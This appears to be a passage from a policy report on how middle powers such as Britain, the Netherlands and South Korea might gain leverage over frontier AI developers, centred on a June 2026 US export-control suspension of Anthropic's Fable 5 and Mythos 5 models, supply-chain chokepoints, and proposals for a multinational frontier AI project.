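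Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four parts: human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and use of AI for people's benefit. The independent checks would extend to other developers something like what OpenAI and Anthropic already allow the institute to do.

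The United States has been pushing the other way. Stan (2026) reported in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official said the country would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. G20 ministers backed the American position unanimously, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, which argues that China signed because both superpowers gain from weak outside rules. If that is right, neither superpower is looking for the kind of broker Tran describes.

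Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the London foreign-affairs think tank Chatham House, thinks that Britain can lead on this through its presidency but needs the United States and China on board. Getting both on board within a year looks hard. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, also describes disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers were already struggling in October to agree how far Britain's own rules should go. British law doesn't yet require independent checks, so it is awkward for Britain to ask other governments for them.

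Another route is to begin with the middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help them cooperate, since more of them now see the need. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), also from Chatham House, is more pessimistic and argues that rapid progress may be politically possible only after a crisis. Schwab and colleagues list the obstacles that Chatham House sees, including that private companies hold the data on what their models can do. Britain's institute has overcome that obstacle with the companies that give it access. An agreement among middle powers would add most if it covered the developers that don't, including Chinese ones, but those companies would need a reason to accept it.

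## The June 2026 cut-off, and leverage from supplying instead of buying

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using the model, including the institute's British staff. Over the next two and a half weeks, governments outside the United States found out how much they could do about losing access to a leading model.

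### From wider access to none

Access was widening at the beginning of June. Anthropic thought its Mythos models too good at hacking for general sale, but since April it had given selected organisations access to one of them, Mythos Preview, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The programme started with about 50 partners, each of which had to meet security requirements, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that on 2 June Anthropic offered places to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, in fields such as power and healthcare. A day earlier, Bloomberg had reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to join.

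Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. The Emirates and Singapore are missing, although they have the world's highest shares of people using AI, far above Japan's. The list is incomplete, but Anthropic seems to have looked for partners more in countries friendly to the United States than in those where AI use is most widespread.

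On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that keep users away from its hacking abilities. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

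The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The company said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic complied, but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

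In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), but later dropped that restriction too.

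### What Anthropic agreed to, and with whom

Anthropic made its promises to the American government and to American companies. It would give federal authorities new frontier models before release to check for weaknesses, and assign its own research teams to the government's concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared plan for responding to jailbreaks. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic told customers the restored Fable 5 would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards.

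As safety pressure, the cut-off worked better than any block or summons by a middle power. Officials complained about hacking, and within 18 days Anthropic had changed Fable 5 for users everywhere, making it somewhat less useful. Part of the outcome might have happened anyway. Testing before release was not new, since the US government, the British institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But it is hard to believe that Anthropic would have made its best public model worse at ordinary coding without that pressure.

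Washington forced the cut-off by forbidding Anthropic to supply any foreigner, even inside the United States, an order the company could obey only by switching the models off for everyone. Britain's testers could see as much of the safeguards as anyone outside the company, but they had no say in whether the model stayed on sale.

### What the allies could do about it

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) within days of the order. He thinks the countries that tried to protest or negotiate misunderstood what had happened. In his account, officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they worked fast. Allies were "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy", he wrote, and nobody in Washington had seriously considered them. If he is right, Washington had no demand that allies could meet to get the models back.

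Bove's account of how the controls ended includes Lutnick, Anthropic and a few large American companies, but no foreign government. If an ally threatened to cancel contracts or close its market, it did so quietly. Such a threat would have been odd anyway, because it would have punished a company that already wanted to restore access and was losing sales every day it couldn't. To put pressure on Washington, a government would have had to threaten something else, such as American exports in general, over a model that its own firms had used for three days.

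Forethought recommends wide adoption partly because AI companies would lose more by cutting off a country that uses more AI. That is a sensible safeguard against a company that wants to drop a customer, but it didn't help in June, when Anthropic wanted to keep its customers and its government stopped it. Owning shares didn't help either. State funds from Singapore and Abu Dhabi had invested in Anthropic, and their countries lost access to the models like everyone else.

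When officials began to restore access, they started with Americans, while the foreign hospitals and power companies that Anthropic had invited weeks earlier had to wait.

Allies may also have been lucky that Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. American customers lost Fable 5 too, so the company had plenty of voters and businesses on its side at home. Greenberg Traurig advises firms to identify which of their staff are foreign nationals and which of their systems can call a controlled model. If developers and their customers get good at this, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and few Americans would have a reason to complain.

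### Why June was a mild test

Almost nobody depended on Fable 5 yet, because it had been on sale for only three days. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's model. The firms with real trouble were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model. Some Glasswing partners may have lost nothing, because the programme had given them the earlier Mythos Preview and Anthropic named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as affected.

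In the imaginary country, five million users of foreign AI add $20 billion a year to output. If the older model delivers 90% of that gain, going without the newer one costs the country $2 billion a year, or about $100 million over 19 days. That is 0.005% of its annual output, too little to make a government start a trade dispute.

The loss would be larger in cyber defence, where the best models have the largest lead. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They do not think this was dangerous yet, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. But the exposure grows as the models improve.

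In July the British and American institutes tested an open substitute, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can now download, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a paying customer would not have had the full benefit of that lead.

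Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several precautions, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computing capacity for running models, open models as a backup, and ordinary security work. Only the guarantees would have kept Fable 5 running in June, and only if Washington had honoured them. Domestic data centres could not have done so, because they can run only the models their owners have the right to run, and nobody outside Anthropic had Fable 5's weights.

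In February, in *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, urged middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Ball called the June order "simply cartoonish". The order does not make the advice to adopt AI wrong, but that advice depends on the seller being allowed to sell.

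### Making something that developers need

Supplying AI developers, rather than buying from them, is the only kind of leverage that could affect the early stages of development, where some of the worst risks arise. A ban on sales in Europe cannot affect a model that a company is still training in California, but a shortage of chips can, because training uses most of the chips.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government decides where ASML may send them and, under American pressure, has never let one go to China. The Netherlands has therefore already used this power, but for security and on behalf of the United States, whose developers it would have to confront over AI safety.

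Using ASML to put pressure on AI developers would be clumsy. ASML sells to chip factories, mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. The factories make chips for Nvidia, Nvidia sells to cloud companies, and cloud companies rent computing to Anthropic. Every one of those contracts would have to include a Dutch condition on safety testing, and a factory that lost its machines would also stop making chips for phones and cars. Machines already installed would keep working, though they need ASML's parts and engineers, so a developer might not notice a cut-off for a year or more. ASML also makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, where the American government could block their supply.

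South Korea's factories make most of the world's memory chips, including much of the special memory that AI processors need. A pause in chip deliveries would be felt much sooner than a pause in deliveries of chipmaking machines. It would also hurt South Korea's largest export, shift orders to the American producer Micron, and annoy the United States, whose troops defend South Korea. According to Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026), Samsung and SK were reportedly among the organisations getting Mythos in June. Their chips may have helped them get access. If so, South Korea's position in the supply chain gave its companies a useful tool, but not a say in how Anthropic trains it.

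AI developers are short of computing power, and Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one xAI data centre, according to Leicht. A country with spare electricity can help ease the shortage. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment modelled data centre finances in June 2026 and found that how quickly a site starts running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. In their example, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life.

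If that scales up, a government that could connect a 1,000-megawatt site a year sooner than anyone else would be offering something worth about $5 billion. In the bargaining example, a month of extra testing before a worldwide launch cost the developer $850 million, so early power would more than cover five such months. This is the most attractive trade in the supply chain, because the state offers a benefit instead of a threat and has less reason to fear retaliation.

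This leverage still has weaknesses. The saving goes to whoever owns the data centre, which is often a cloud company and not the developer. Other countries with spare power can offer the same speed without conditions. And once the data centre is built, the state has given up what it was bargaining with, unless it is prepared to cut off the electricity, which would frighten away later investors.

| | What the state could withhold | What it would cost the state | How states have used it so far |
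|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Export licences for EUV machines | Sales of its most valuable company; American retaliation | To keep the machines from China |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Its largest export; strain on its military alliance | To win waivers for its own factories |
| Hosts of data centres | Permits and grid connections | Investment that goes to another country | To attract investment and computing |

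No state is known to have used any of these to demand a safer model. Britain's non-binding memorandum with OpenAI probably comes closest, since it covers both data centres and technical information for the AI Security Institute, but it does not make one conditional on the other.

Most people who recommend supply leverage want it to secure access to models, a share of the growth, or military protection, rather than influence over AI safety. Chatham House describes specialising in one segment of the supply chain as a way for middle powers to gain influence. Leicht made a similar argument in January 2025. If AI multiplies the output of the factories that use it, an ally with many factories adds a lot to the American side in a contest with China, which gives Washington a reason to share its models. He lists industrial data, robotics and manufacturing capacity alongside chipmaking as sources of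 leverage.

Leicht is cautious because Washington could retaliate. He told Reed that it could impose tariffs on unrelated goods or withdraw intelligence that Europe relies on in connection with Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy would protect against this. In *The Moonshot* he writes that chokepoints are "only of limited use" in normal conditions. If a Dutch prime minister risked retaliation to get better tests for biological weapons, the whole world would benefit, but the Netherlands alone would bear the consequences.

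### A frontier model of their own

The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that middle powers avoid depending on others by combining their resources and developing advanced AI together. It argues that countries that adopt American or Chinese systems risk being denied models or given bad terms, while those that hold back may fall behind in science, industry and war.

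Leicht's estimates of what that might cost add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion over four years, though he warns that they could be off by a lot.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Payments to households, regions and industries to limit the political backlash | 80 |
| Staff, including the shares they give up at American companies | 65 |
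| Taking over public supercomputers and renting others until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

He told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

AI agents now do much of the work in a frontier laboratory, and the best ones are American. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. So a project meant to end dependence on American AI would start by buying it, and would need American chips as well.

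Leicht's answer is what he calls a coercion shield. If Washington stopped chip exports, the coalition would stop exporting EUV machines and raw materials, and memory chips too if South Korea had joined. He hopes this would lead Nvidia, which needs those supplies and likes having many customers, to advocate for the project in Washington. The demand is modest because the coalition would only be asking America to keep selling chips. But it would use up its members' best bargaining tool and leave little leverage for other purposes such as safety.

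Membership is also a problem. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could come together quickly, but he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because of their security ties with the United States. Between them, those three have the memory chips, a lot of the talent and a government that knows how to test models. He also expects Washington to offer individual members deals to leave, so he proposes making each country hand over most of its funding at the start, with no way to take it back.

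He rejects a cheaper version that stays a few months behind the leaders. If Washington restricts access to the best models, he argues, the follower can no longer study them, and second place won't be enough. If it doesn't, countries may as well import the models and spend the money on using them. The second argument is more convincing than the first, because a British bank that lost Fable 5 would surely rather have a model six months behind than none, and the project would need to pass through that stage anyway.

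Leicht says readers may take the essay either as a plan or as proof that it can't be done, and he expects governments not to carry it out. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on sovereign AI but worries that it is also an argument for doing nothing.

The coalition's success would both help and hurt safety. As hosts, its governments would have the power over a developer that Washington used in June, and under Leicht's design, senior officials from each country would tell the laboratory which policy limits it may not cross. But the governments would also own a company that had joined the race late, and would have to justify half a trillion dollars of public money, which would put them in a poor position to ask for another month of testing. Any influence the coalition gained would come from building AI, which is the opposite of claim B.

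### Caffarra's objection

Leicht's preferred plan is much cheaper. European manufacturers would combine their data and know-how with American models, and each side would come to need the other too much to cheat it. Caffarra (2026), a competition economist, attacks this plan in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She thinks the question is who controls the combined system once the factory and the model are integrated, and that having more bargaining chips when the deal is signed will not settle it. She argues that Europe lost that contest in cloud computing and is about to lose it again, with "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She also rejects the term "middle power" because she thinks it casts Europe as a supplicant.

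The June cut-off gives her argument some support. Suppose a German pump maker hands an American developer ten years of records on how its pumps fail. If the developer suddenly loses permission to serve the pump maker, the pump maker can't take back the records. Leicht could answer that the pump maker produces new data every day and that the developer can't make pumps. That protects the pump maker as long as the new data is worth more than the records it has already handed over.

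Caffarra calls industrial AI an important path for Europe, but she wants Europe to run it on its own computing and software. She and Leicht differ mainly over how good Europe's own models need to be. Leicht thinks they have to match the best American ones, while Caffarra mocks the evidence that smaller, specialised models are worse as coming from the frontier laboratories' own announcements. If a modest model can run a pump factory well, Europe can be independent without spending Leicht's $500 billion. If it can't, Caffarra's plan would leave European factories with worse tools than their competitors.

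Neither plan does much for frontier safety. Leicht's would use Europe's bargaining power to get access and a share of the revenue. Under Caffarra's, European firms would stop being customers and would have little influence over how Anthropic trains its next model.

### Four futures, and where adoption is enough

How much this matters depends on the frontier premium, or how far ahead the best models are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) combines the premium with the speed of progress to give four scenarios. It defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The other three scenarios' positions in this table are inferred from their names. The last column is this report's assessment, not Carnegie's, and is based on the evidence about buyers and suppliers.

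| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Is adoption alone a sound strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Yes |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Yes, for countries whose firms can change quickly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Only for countries in the top tier |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | No |

When the premium is small, a country can buy from several suppliers and fall back on open models. It loses little if one government cuts it off, so it can safely spend its money on training and software. If progress is slow, it also has time to catch up, as Japan did with twentieth-century inventions. If progress is fast, the danger is domestic. Leicht told Reed that rigid labour markets could keep workers in jobs that AI does better until their employers fail all at once, which is a reason to change how an economy uses AI rather than where it gets AI.

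Claim B is also most plausible when the premium is small, but influence over developers matters less in that case. If open models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, a criminal who wants help with an attack can download an open model, so safer practice at Anthropic protects fewer people.

If access to AI models were tiered, a hospital in Toronto might get the best models while one in Nairobi gets last year's. Canada could still benefit from heavy use, but that would depend on how much priority Washington gives it. The June list of Glasswing countries gives an idea of which countries might get the highest priority.

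In Chokepoint World, one company or a few pull ahead and stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. America also keeps its lead in chips. The American government then has the means and motive to ration the best systems, and the Carnegie researchers see the beginnings of this in the June orders. A country that had rebuilt its hospitals and factories around those systems would be in the worst position, with the most to lose and nothing to trade. The researchers think such countries should look for a place in the supply chain, and that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future. Leicht's "limited use" doesn't contradict this, because he is thinking of what a threat can achieve today, while they value chokepoints as insurance.

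Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is progressing fast and that the premium on the best models varies by task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months before. In July, open models were far behind the best models at hacking, but the gap was narrowing. Governments also affect the premium. For 19 days in June, Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, so they had to rely on the next best model, however far behind it was. If Washington restricted models for longer, followers would have nothing to copy and the gap would grow.

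Developing a chokepoint takes time that countries may not have. Winter-Levy and colleagues cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors as a bet that paid off, but Taiwan made it in the early 1980s. The Netherlands and South Korea already have chokepoints. The quickest option for Canada or Australia is probably to supply electricity and land for data centres. But a data centre in Canada would not have kept Fable 5 available to Canadians in June, because the order applied based on people's nationality, not the computers' location.
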